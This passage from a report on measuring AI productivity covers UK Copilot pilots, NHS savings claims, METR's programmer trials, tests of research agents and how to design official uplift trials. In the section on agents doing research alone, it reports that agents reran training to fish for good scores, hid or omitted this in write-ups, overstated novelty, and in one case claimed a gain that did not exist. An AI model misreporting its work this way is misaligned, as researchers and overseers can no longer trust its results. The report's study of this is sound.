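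Microsoft's usage dashboard provided another check that did not depend on anyone's memory. Over the whole pilot, the average licence holder in the department performed 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. For these people to have saved the cross-government average of 26 minutes a day, each action would have had to save about 23 minutes. Summarising a long meeting with Copilot might save that much, but help with an email probably wouldn't, since the observed saving on emails was 13 seconds.

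### Evidence without a counterfactual

The Department for Business and Trade called its work a mixture of "theory-based" evaluation and "evidence without a counterfactual". A theory-based evaluation sets out the steps by which a tool should lead to a result and checks whether each step seems to happen. For example, Copilot might help someone draft a briefing faster, and that person might then use the time saved for other work. Evidence without a counterfactual is information about people who have the tool, such as how often they use it and how much they like it, with no comparison group. Such evidence can show that staff use a product and where it fails, but it can't show how much difference the product made.

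Each diary keeper had named a colleague in a similar job who did not have Copilot. The department called these colleagues a control group, but they were not one in the sense used in trials. Five did the observed tasks, and six others gave their views, five in a group discussion and one by email. The department asked them about their attitudes to AI, what they knew of the rules for using it, and whether they had noticed any effects on their own work from colleagues who had Copilot. It did not record how much work they did, and it had no data on the Copilot users from before the pilot.

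The most important result for judging Copilot's usefulness was that the department found no robust evidence that time savings were leading to better productivity. This does not show that Copilot failed to raise productivity, because the department collected little data on it, explaining that it had not been a key aim. Earlier, the same document lists "productivity" as one of the evaluation's three themes, but the questions under that heading are about time savings and extra tasks. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), the department's own summary, likewise lists the aims as use, time savings and satisfaction.

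A failure to find an effect is stronger evidence against it when the search was more likely to find it. A saving of 26 minutes is about 6% of a working day, and colleagues might well not have noticed if Copilot users got 6% more done. If each of the six colleagues had a one-in-ten chance of noticing such a gain, the chance that none of them noticed it would be 0.9^6, or about 53%. If there was no gain, the chance that none of them noticed one would be close to 100%. That result is therefore about twice as likely with no gain as with a gain of 6%, which would move a reader from even odds to about two to one against the gain. This is only weak evidence. An evaluation that measured output in a few hundred offices with and without Copilot, and found no difference, would be far stronger evidence against a gain.

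The department chose some licence holders at random, so the staff not picked in that draw would have made a fair comparison group, but it never collected data on their work.

In interviews, some people said they spent the time they saved on policy work or strategy, while others said they went to training sessions or took a walk at lunch. A walk may benefit the employee and even improve the quality of the afternoon's work, but it would not appear in the department's output.

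Copilot also had benefits that measures of time saved don't capture. A user with a hearing disability could relax in meetings without worrying about missing something, and a user with dyslexia felt more confident writing reports. Respondents who described themselves as neurodiverse were more likely than others to recommend Copilot. The statistical evidence for this is modest, because the department tested many groups and accepted results that would occur by chance up to one time in ten. The interviews are consistent with it, though. An employer could reasonably buy licences for these users even if the average employee gained little.

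### The same product in other trials

The Australian government ran a trial across many agencies, and its survey shows how the wording of a question can affect the answer. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Survey questions*, users had to answer "how many hours per day has Copilot helped you save" for each of several areas, including searching for information, summarising it and preparing a first draft. The question is worded as if Copilot did save time. It can also lead to double counting, because someone who drafts a paper usually has to search for information first and may credit the same half-hour to both. A respondent who put down 15 minutes for each of six areas would have claimed an hour and a half a day, perhaps without considering whether the total was plausible.

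The survey also asked people how much they agreed with statements such as one that Copilot had "been a net positive on my work". People tend to agree with survey statements, so a favourable statement tends to get a somewhat favourable answer. Australia's Treasury ran a separate 14-week trial with 218 people in 2024. Staff there found Copilot less useful than they had expected, according to Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*.

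Other British trials had average savings below 26 minutes a day. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that 3,549 office staff at the Department for Work and Pensions saved an average of 19 minutes a day in a six-month trial, which excluded frontline staff such as those in job centres. Office Watch, a site that covers Microsoft's office software, puts the saving in the tax authority's trial at about 60 minutes a week, or 12 a day, and considers that trial better designed than the others.

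In the annual survey of the whole civil service, 27% of staff believed that AI tools saved them at least an hour a week, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. A saving of 26 minutes a day would be more than two hours a week. The two results are compatible because the survey included people who had no Copilot licence or did not use AI at all. But they suggest that multiplying 26 minutes by the number of civil servants would overstate the total time saved.

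It is hard to tell how much of the spread from 12 to 26 minutes reflects real differences between workplaces. The tax authority may have measured better, or its staff may have had less use for Copilot. The Department for Business and Trade warned against comparing its findings with those of other departments, because each had chosen its own methods and aims. Twelve bodies tried Copilot in the same three months but produced figures that cannot be properly compared. With a shared method, they could have learned which kinds of work benefit.

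### Redbox, a tool built within government

While evaluating Copilot, the Department for Business and Trade was also developing a rival, Redbox, an assistant based on large language models. Staff can upload documents to Redbox, ask questions about them and have them summarised, according to the department's *DBT: Redbox*. A team in another department wrote the original program and released the code, and the trade department built its own version.

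The department was publicly optimistic before its formal trial began. In *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT*, Laing (2024) described promising early results from a first group of users and mentioned that departments were under pressure to find £5.5 billion of efficiency savings that year. The trial ran from December 2024 to March 2025. The evaluation came out on 28 September 2026, on the page for *Redbox@DBT trial* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026). That department had replaced DBT in July.

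A government that judges its own tool is not independent by the definition used here, because it gains from a good result. It has no sales to protect, but its officials have budgets, careers and earlier public statements to defend, and a minister who has promised savings would like to see them. The Redbox evaluation therefore resembles a developer's test of its own product. The same department built the tool, evaluated it and decided when to publish. The evaluation still has some advantages over most company tests, because the department published a full 53-page report and citizens can use freedom of information law to ask for more.

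Redbox also complicates the Copilot evaluation, because a department developing its own assistant has a possible reason to be hard on a commercial one. Nothing in the evaluation suggests that this happened, and the department's most sceptical choices, such as discounting unused outputs, are easy to defend on their merits. Still, the central unit may not be the only tester with an interest in the outcome.

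The department took 18 months to publish the Redbox evaluation, compared with about six months for the cross-government Copilot experiment and eight for the department's own Copilot pilot. The reorganisation in July 2026 may explain some of the delay, but the trial had ended more than a year earlier.

The delay probably did little harm to the Department for Business and Trade itself, because its staff could use the findings long before anyone else saw them. Its *From Redbox to Assist* (2026) describes how lessons from users led the department to turn Redbox into DBT Assist, which offers separate tools for particular jobs, such as checking submissions to ministers or looking up companies. The paper also argues that the most valuable AI applications in government are not the most general ones. That claim bears directly on whether to buy a general assistant such as Copilot, but the department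 made it in February 2026, seven months before outsiders could read the evaluation.

Other public bodies made their choices in the meantime. The central version of Redbox closed in December 2025, and the health service signed a very large Copilot contract in June 2026. By September 2026 the evaluation described a tool that had since changed and models that were nearly two years old. Because AI products change this quickly, a short report after three months would probably have been more useful than a thorough one after 18.

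### From 43 minutes to half a million licences

The largest of these pilots took place in the National Health Service (NHS). According to Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025), more than 30,000 workers in 90 NHS organisations tried Copilot and saved a reported 43 minutes per person per day. In June 2026, NHS England cited the same figure when it announced that 505,000 clinicians and support staff would get Copilot (*500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*). Constantin (2026) puts the value of the deal at roughly £120 million in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*.

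The 43-minute figure came from NHS England's own pilot. Constantin notes that NHS England had published no method for it, and Digital Health reports that the results rested on participants' own estimates of the time they saved. A figure from a buyer's trial is better than one from the seller, but this evidence is self-reported, like the cross-government survey's, and comes with less detail about how it was collected.

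NHS England equated saving 43 minutes a day with saving five weeks per person per year. Over 220 working days, 43 minutes a day is 158 hours, or just over four 37.5-hour weeks. To save five weeks, a person would have to save 43 minutes on about 260 days, which is every weekday of the year with no holidays.

The monthly total is more puzzling, because it seems to imply a much smaller saving than 43 minutes a day. The estimate published with the pilot's results in October 2025 was that Copilot could save up to 400,000 hours a month. An estimate of the money saved, published at the same time, assumed 100,000 users. If those users each saved 43 minutes on 20 working days a month, the total would be about 1.4 million hours. A total of 400,000 hours is only 4 hours a month per user, or 12 minutes per working day. Office Watch found a figure of 4 hours a month in the NHS's own report on the pilot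 and pointed out that it almost exactly matches the tax authority's result.

The 400,000 hours might instead refer only to the 30,000 people in the pilot, who would together save about 430,000 hours a month at 43 minutes a day. But the government presented the total as the saving from a full rollout, which makes little sense for a group that already had Copilot. The 4-hour figure in the report makes the first explanation more likely. If it is right, the NHS published an estimate of the saving per person alongside a total that implied a saving less than a third as large.

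If each of the 505,000 people in the full rollout saved 43 minutes per working day, they would save about 362,000 hours a day, the equivalent of some 48,000 full-time staff. Over a month of 21 working days, that would be 7.6 million hours. If each person instead saved 4 hours a month, the total would be 2 million hours. Both monthly totals are consistent with NHS England's promise of "millions of hours of staff time per month".

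The deal might be worth the money whether Copilot saves 43 minutes a day or 12. At £120 million for 505,000 people, it costs about £240 each. If an hour of staff time costs the NHS £25, Copilot has to save each person fewer than ten hours to pay for itself. That would take 14 working days at 43 minutes a day, or about 48 at 12 minutes. This leaves out the cost of training and of correcting mistakes, but it suggests that the difference between the two estimates probably didn't decide the purchase. The calculation depends much more on whether people save any time, and on whether the NHS gets anything for it. The NHS may gain nothing from the four minutes a manager saves here and there, while an hour that a nurse saves on paperwork has a clear use.

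Quartz (2026) reports that NHS organisations will receive Copilot licences according to headcount, starting at around 2,000 each. If the people who joined the pilot were keener than average, as the trade department's volunteers seem to have been, the average saving will fall as Copilot reaches colleagues who did not ask for it.

Microsoft then cited the pilot in its own announcement of the agreement. In this way, a public body reports users' estimate as a finding, and the seller uses it to persuade the next customer. That customer may reasonably assume that a health service with no shares in Microsoft has checked the number.

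### What British businesses report

Public-sector pilots may not reflect what happens in private firms, which have stronger reasons to turn saved time into lower costs or higher sales. The UK government has begun surveying firms about AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports the results of the first round, held in early 2025. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) describes the second, which completed 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses between January and April 2026. The share of businesses using AI had doubled to 32%, while a smaller share of those users reported gains in productivity.

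This could mean that AI had disappointed its users, or that the mix of users had changed. Suppose 16 of every 100 businesses used AI in the first round and 12 of them, or 75%, reported a gain. A year later those 12 still report a gain, but 16 more businesses have started using AI and only 8 of them report one. Now 20 of 32 users report a gain, or 62.5%, even though no business has changed its mind. Early adopters often have the most to gain from a technology, and newcomers have had less time to learn it. Following the same firms from one year to the next would help separate this effect from real disappointment.

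The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), the page that introduces the survey results, describes the effects on productivity as self-reported. The Copilot pilots have the same basic limit.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia, found even less sign of an effect so far. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than the two hours and ten minutes a week that users in the cross-government trial said they saved. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If everyone in their firms saved the trial's 26 minutes a day and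 used that time as productively as the rest of their day, the gain would be about 6%.

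## Independent experiments on programmers and researchers

The Copilot pilots relied mostly on users' own estimates of how much time they saved. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested how reliable such estimates are. It asked 16 experienced programmers to do real work and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

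The AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is a poor guide to how today's tools affect programmers. The gap between felt and measured speed may be more applicable today, since it probably depends more on people than on models.

### How METR timed programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Because the programmers defined each task before the coin flip, they couldn't look more productive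 by splitting AI-assisted work into smaller pieces, as they could in studies that count lines of code or completed changes.

On tasks that allowed AI, the programmers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, at an average of two hours each. METR paid them $150 an hour, so their time cost about $74,000.

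The effect is the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus 1. The raw averages gave a slowdown of 34%. Judging by the programmers' own forecasts, the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and correcting for this reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. This is fairly good evidence that AI did not save these programmers time, but the trial was too small to show how much time they lost.

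| Whose estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting the result | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting the result | −38% |
| The programmers, before starting | −24% |
| The programmers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

By these averages, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it, while the programmers would have estimated 80 minutes.

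The programmers knew roughly how long each task had taken, because they recorded the times themselves, and METR checked a sample against screen recordings. They were also fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest. But they couldn't observe how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse. Civil servants estimating how much time Copilot saved them had the same difficulty, and they usually didn't write down the time for each task.

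Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers expected too much of AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and the models lacked knowledge that contributors had never written down. Finally, the models were unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. METR warned that the trial was too small to establish any single cause.

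### Programmers who would not give up AI

METR started a second trial with a similar design in August 2025. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, estimate that with AI the returning programmers took 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

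Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up. METR still thinks AI probably made these programmers faster, and by more than the estimates suggest, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. By late 2025 many programmers were using AI agents, and an increasing share did not want to do half of their work without them, so some stayed out of the trial. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

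A trial can miss most of a real gain if programmers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine and a half hours each and the other two to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the programmer keeps those two out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 5%.

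METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made programmers less willing to work without AI. Some didn't finish the tasks they had to do without it, and one finished none of them. Others did something else while an agent worked on a task, so they had trouble saying how long either task took.

The reluctance could be evidence that AI is useful, because people seldom turn down paid work to keep a tool that does nothing for them. But it doesn't measure how much time the tool saves. In the first trial, many programmers kept using Cursor even though they had been slower with AI on average, and some said the work took less effort with it.

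The difference between the 19% slowdown of early 2025 and the 18% speed-up among returning programmers does not establish that the tools transformed their work within a year. The returning group was only ten people, and they chose different tasks under different conditions. The intervals for the two estimates also overlap slightly, between 2% and 9% slower. METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

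In 2026 METR also surveyed 349 technical workers. The typical respondent put the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI tools, though METR gave reasons to be sceptical of figures that large. METR distinguished value from speed because AI changes which tasks people do (METR, 2026). An analyst might use an agent to make a chart in ten minutes that would have taken five hours by hand. That is 30 times faster, but if the analyst would never have made the chart otherwise, the gain is only what the chart is worth. The UK trade department had met the same problem in its Copilot diaries, and it counted time spent on such extra tasks as a loss.

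### Comparing one model with another

If programmers refuse to work without AI, an evaluator can give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, describes a pilot of this method. METR randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer model, Fable 5. All participants had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

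Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users had reached after eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Since everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back tasks where AI helps most.

The speed-up of 1.8 measures how much faster people with Fable 5 reached the result that people with Opus 4.6 had by the end of the day, not how much more they achieved overall. Suppose the script took 60 minutes to run at first, and people with Opus 4.6 got it down to 20 minutes by the end of the day. People with Fable 5 might have got it to 20 minutes after 4.4 hours and then improved it only to 18. METR would still report a speed-up of 1.8, although the final scripts were almost equally fast. The figure would be more useful to an employer who cares about finishing early than to one who cares about the quality of the script.

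The pilot also had only one task, and more participants would not have changed that. The task was well suited to AI because anyone can check whether a script runs faster by running it. The result doesn't show how much faster people would be at other work, such as deciding which experiment to run. It also doesn't show the benefit of using AI over not using it, though it is relevant to a company that already pays for a model and is considering a newer one.

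A US export control directive made Fable 5 unavailable to all customers from June 12 to July 1, 2026, which allowed another comparison, this time in ordinary work. The strongest model still available was Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares Fable 5 users' *pull requests* before, during and after the suspension. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which the project's maintainers *merge* if they accept it.

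Programmers who had never used Fable 5 served as the control group, in a method called *difference-in-differences*. If the share of merged changes fell from 80% to 77% among Fable 5 users and from 80% to 78% in the control group, the researchers would attribute one percentage point of the drop to the loss of the model. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

The conclusion in the paper's title doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's 1.8, because someone who works twice as fast and proposes changes of the same quality will have the same share of them accepted. The number of changes merged per week is closer to a measure of speed. The researchers examined that number for eight ordinary model upgrades, but programmers chose when to switch, so that part of the study can't separate the effect of the model from differences between programmers who upgrade early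 and those who don't.

Benchmark scores may also overstate what a model adds to real projects. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would refuse to merge about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark.

### Agents doing research alone

Two other groups tested whether AI agents can do a research project from start to finish. These tests don't measure uplift, because no human works with the agent.

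Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on graphics chips and no internet access. Neither had seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong existing baseline. But Sol's method slowed training, and part of its score came from lucky reruns, so Epoch AI corrected for both and lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it did.

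The agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were. This makes the agents less useful, because a researcher who has to check every result before relying on it loses some of the time the agent saved.

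Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished writing up the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it had probably memorised the human method, which it partly rebuilt without mentioning it. Even so, it did not match the original result. Because of such contamination, an outside tester can use a test of this kind for only a short time before needing a new discovery.

Epoch AI compared Sol with a single project that succeeded, but many human projects fail. Researchers given the same task and computing time might also have failed to match that project's result, so Sol's score of 15% doesn't mean it is 15% as good as a human researcher.

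Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided the contamination problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by using unpublished papers. They took the main research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

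Human reviewers gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help. Their initial ideas were similar to those of the human authors, but the agents tested them on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented the failures as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out problems that the human reviewers later found too, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished early, with more than half of the model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same problems.

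The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that blind conference review would have been worse. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that were accepted.

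Two papers are a small sample, since an agent that could answer half of all such questions would fail on both a quarter of the time. The low scores make it less likely that these agents were merely unlucky, but they don't show how often an agent would succeed in other fields or with a later model.

More recent tests had similar results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

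An agent that fails all these tests can still be very useful. If it does the engineering well but has poor judgment, a researcher who supplies the judgment may get much more done. The tests of agents working alone did not measure that kind of cooperation, but METR's pilot with Fable 5 did, on one task.

### Money and access

METR and Epoch AI both ask the public for donations. AI companies also give METR free access to their models, though it can buy access to most products. Kirgis and most of the project's core team work at Princeton University. Six of the paper's 24 authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, so a state body already helps test whether AI can do research. The project belongs to a series called CRUX. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) sets out the series' working rules, which include publishing the agents' logs and recording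 any human help.

METR's trials with programmers needed no special access, because participants could use products already on the market. Testing an unreleased model or a company's internal work requires the consent of the company, which can attach conditions. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. METR (2026) worked without pay on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and had ten business days of access for its capability tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text.

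METR's largest study of this kind assessed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on models, computing and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

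Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended on it. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and it isn't obvious which result the company would have preferred, since rapid progress attracts investors but also worries regulators. Even so, the assessment was not fully independent in the sense used here, because METR did not control what it could publish.

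### Sponsor or design

GitHub's own study found that programmers were 55% faster with AI, and METR found them 19% slower. The difference may come from the tasks rather than from METR's independence, so both results could be right. GitHub gave everyone the same short exercise, while METR used real tasks in large projects that the participants knew well.

METR's own results also vary widely. Its trials found a 19% slowdown and then small, uncertain gains, while respondents to its survey thought AI made their work up to twice as valuable. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies an uplift of more than two times for individual researchers. All these estimates came from one nonprofit, so independence can't explain the differences between them, which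 depend on the tools, the people and what METR measured.

Developers who use similar methods can also get modest results, as Anthropic did in its trial with engineers learning a new code library.

Independence probably affects which studies get done and published. A company selling a coding assistant has little reason to test it on people who know their code better than any model does, although many professional programmers are in that position. It also has less reason to publish a finding that the assistant slowed them down. METR, a nonprofit, is tempted to publish such a finding because surprising results get it more attention.

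Isolating the sponsor's influence would require a comparison like the one Oostrom made of psychiatric drug trials. A seller of coding assistants and an outside group would have to run the same trial separately, with the same model and the same kinds of projects and programmers.

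## Designing an official trial of usefulness

A government could run this kind of trial on its own staff without depending on any seller. NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. The draft follows NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers automated tests. Uplift is harder to measure because evaluators have to recruit people, give some of them the AI system and compare the results.

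An official trial should begin by defining uplift, because organisations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research institution RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute used the word for the help AI might give to people planning real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. A trial of usefulness needs RAND's broad definition, but it should also allow for a negative result, since the programmers in METR's first trial were slower with AI.

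Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines for randomized trials of AI, drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves a study. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports practical experience from interviews with 16 people who had run such studies or were running one in mid-2025. Seven of the 16 studies discussed were at least partly about misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but the method and most of the difficulties are much the same in studies of useful work.

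### The claim and the decision it serves

Suppose a benefits agency has 5,000 caseworkers, who each spend 400 hours a year writing letters that explain decisions. A supplier says its assistant cuts that time by 30%. Licences and training would cost £400 per person per year, or £2 million a year in total. If an hour of staff time costs £25, each caseworker has to gain 16 useful hours a year to cover the cost. The agency expects to make good use of only 40% of the time saved, because much of it will come in pieces too short for other work. The assistant therefore has to save each caseworker 40 hours a year, or 10% of the writing time.

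The agency can now test whether the assistant saves more than 10%, which is a better question than whether it helps at all. Kelly and colleagues recommend fixing a threshold like this before seeing any data. They also recommend writing down how the product is supposed to work and how it might fail. Here, the assistant is supposed to draft a letter from the case file, which the caseworker then checks in less time than it would take to write one. The plan fails if caseworkers ignore the assistant, if checking takes as long as writing, or if they send out letters with wrong facts. If the agency records use, checking time and errors separately, it can explain a disappointing result.

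### Comparison, people and tasks

The comparison group's tools should depend on the decision the agency faces. If caseworkers have no AI tool, their ordinary software is the right comparison. If they already have a general chatbot, a comparison with no AI would attribute to the new assistant gains that the agency already gets from the chatbot. The agency might also spend the money on other help, such as better letter templates. If templates alone saved 8% and cost almost nothing, an assistant that saved 10% would be a poor purchase even though it reached the threshold.

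In the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, some comparison groups had only internet search or other non-AI tools, while others had human experts or different software. One interviewee noted that programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub Copilot, so any figure for Copilot's benefit is relative to whatever came before it. Two trials of the same product can therefore report different savings and both be right if their comparison groups had different alternatives.

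Government has an advantage in recruiting participants. Most of the interviewees' studies found them through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches, and one study of legal work used law students because practising lawyers cost too much. The agency can pick caseworkers at random from its own payroll, and it already pays for their time. Some will decline, and the agency should report how many, because a trial of volunteers may overstate the gains for everyone else.

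The agency could set everyone the same practice letters, which would make times easy to compare, or it could use real cases as they arrive. Practice cases tend to have tidy files, and messy files may be what slows an assistant down. Real cases vary more, and staff working on them may talk to each other about the tool. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a conflict between realism and control. For a purchasing decision, real cases seem preferable, as long as the queue assigns them and caseworkers can't choose which ones to do with AI. The result would apply only to letters, not to other tasks such as summarising medical reports.

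### How many letters the trial needs

Writing times are lopsided, because a few letters take all day. Statisticians usually handle this by taking the logarithm of each time, which turns percentage changes into simple differences. The estimate is

δ = mean log time with the assistant − mean log time without it,

and the saving is 1 − e^δ. A saving of 10% corresponds to a δ of −0.105, and a saving of 30% to −0.357.

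The number of letters needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the log times. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the assistant has no effect, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. With a σ of 0.5, about two-thirds of letters that typically take an hour would take between 36 and 99 minutes. To detect a 10% saving, the agency then needs 15.7 × 0.25 / 0.0111, or 354 independent letters per group.

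| True saving | Letters per group, 5% false alarms | Letters per group, 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31 | 53 |
| 10% | 354 | 600 |
| 5% | 1,492 | 2,530 |

The column for 0.5% follows the advice of Kelly and colleagues, who want stricter evidence for new claims because early studies set precedents. Stricter evidence makes sense for a finding that others will repeat for years, but it fits a purchase less well, because turning down a good product also costs money.

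A trial large enough to detect a saving may still be too small to show whether the assistant is worth buying. If the trial has 354 letters per group and finds a saving of 30%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 35%, and the agency can buy the assistant. If it finds a saving of 10%, the interval runs from 3% to 16%, so the agency would know that the assistant saves some time but not whether it saves enough to pay for itself.

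Many existing trials are too small for questions like this. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial in which 110 people each wrote one letter could reliably detect only savings of about 23% or more.

These figures assume that every letter comes from a different caseworker. If each person writes ten, the agency gets ten times as many letters but much less than ten times as much information. A fast writer is likely to be fast on all ten, so the later letters partly repeat what the first one showed. Suppose lasting differences between people account for 30% of the variation in log times. The required number of letters then grows by a factor of

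1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7,

to 1,310 letters from 131 people per group. Ten letters from one person are worth about 2.7 letters from different people. However many letters each person wrote, the agency would still need at least 107 people per group.

### Randomizing by person, task or team

The agency can use fewer caseworkers by randomizing each letter, as METR did with programming tasks. Every caseworker then writes some letters with the assistant and some without, so lasting differences between caseworkers cancel out. Under the same assumptions, 50 caseworkers would be enough if each wrote five letters with the assistant and five without, compared with 262 if the agency randomized by person. This calculation assumes the assistant helps everyone about equally.

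It also assumes that using the assistant on one letter doesn't affect the next. That is doubtful, because a caseworker who likes a paragraph in an AI draft can paste it into later letters. Randomizing by person avoids this problem and is closer to the actual decision, which is whether to give people licences. But colleagues also share paragraphs. If they share them within teams of 12, the agency could randomize whole teams. With one letter per person, and 5% of the variation due to differences between teams, it would need 549 people, or 46 teams, in each group.

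Some precautions take little effort whichever unit the agency chooses. Kelly and colleagues recommend measuring people's experience and skill with AI before randomizing and, in trials with fewer than 500 participants, randomizing separately within each level. This prevents chance from putting most of the new recruits in one group. The agency should also time everyone's letters before the trial. If those times correlate at 0.6 with times during the trial, adjusting for them reduces the number of independent letters needed per group from 354 to 227.

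### Outcomes, time and quality

Before the trial starts, the agency should register one main outcome, the analysis it will run and its rules for excluding data. The main outcome could be the log of the minutes spent on each letter, including time for writing instructions, checking the draft and correcting it. Kelly and colleagues allow changes to the plan if the researchers explain them and also report the original analysis.

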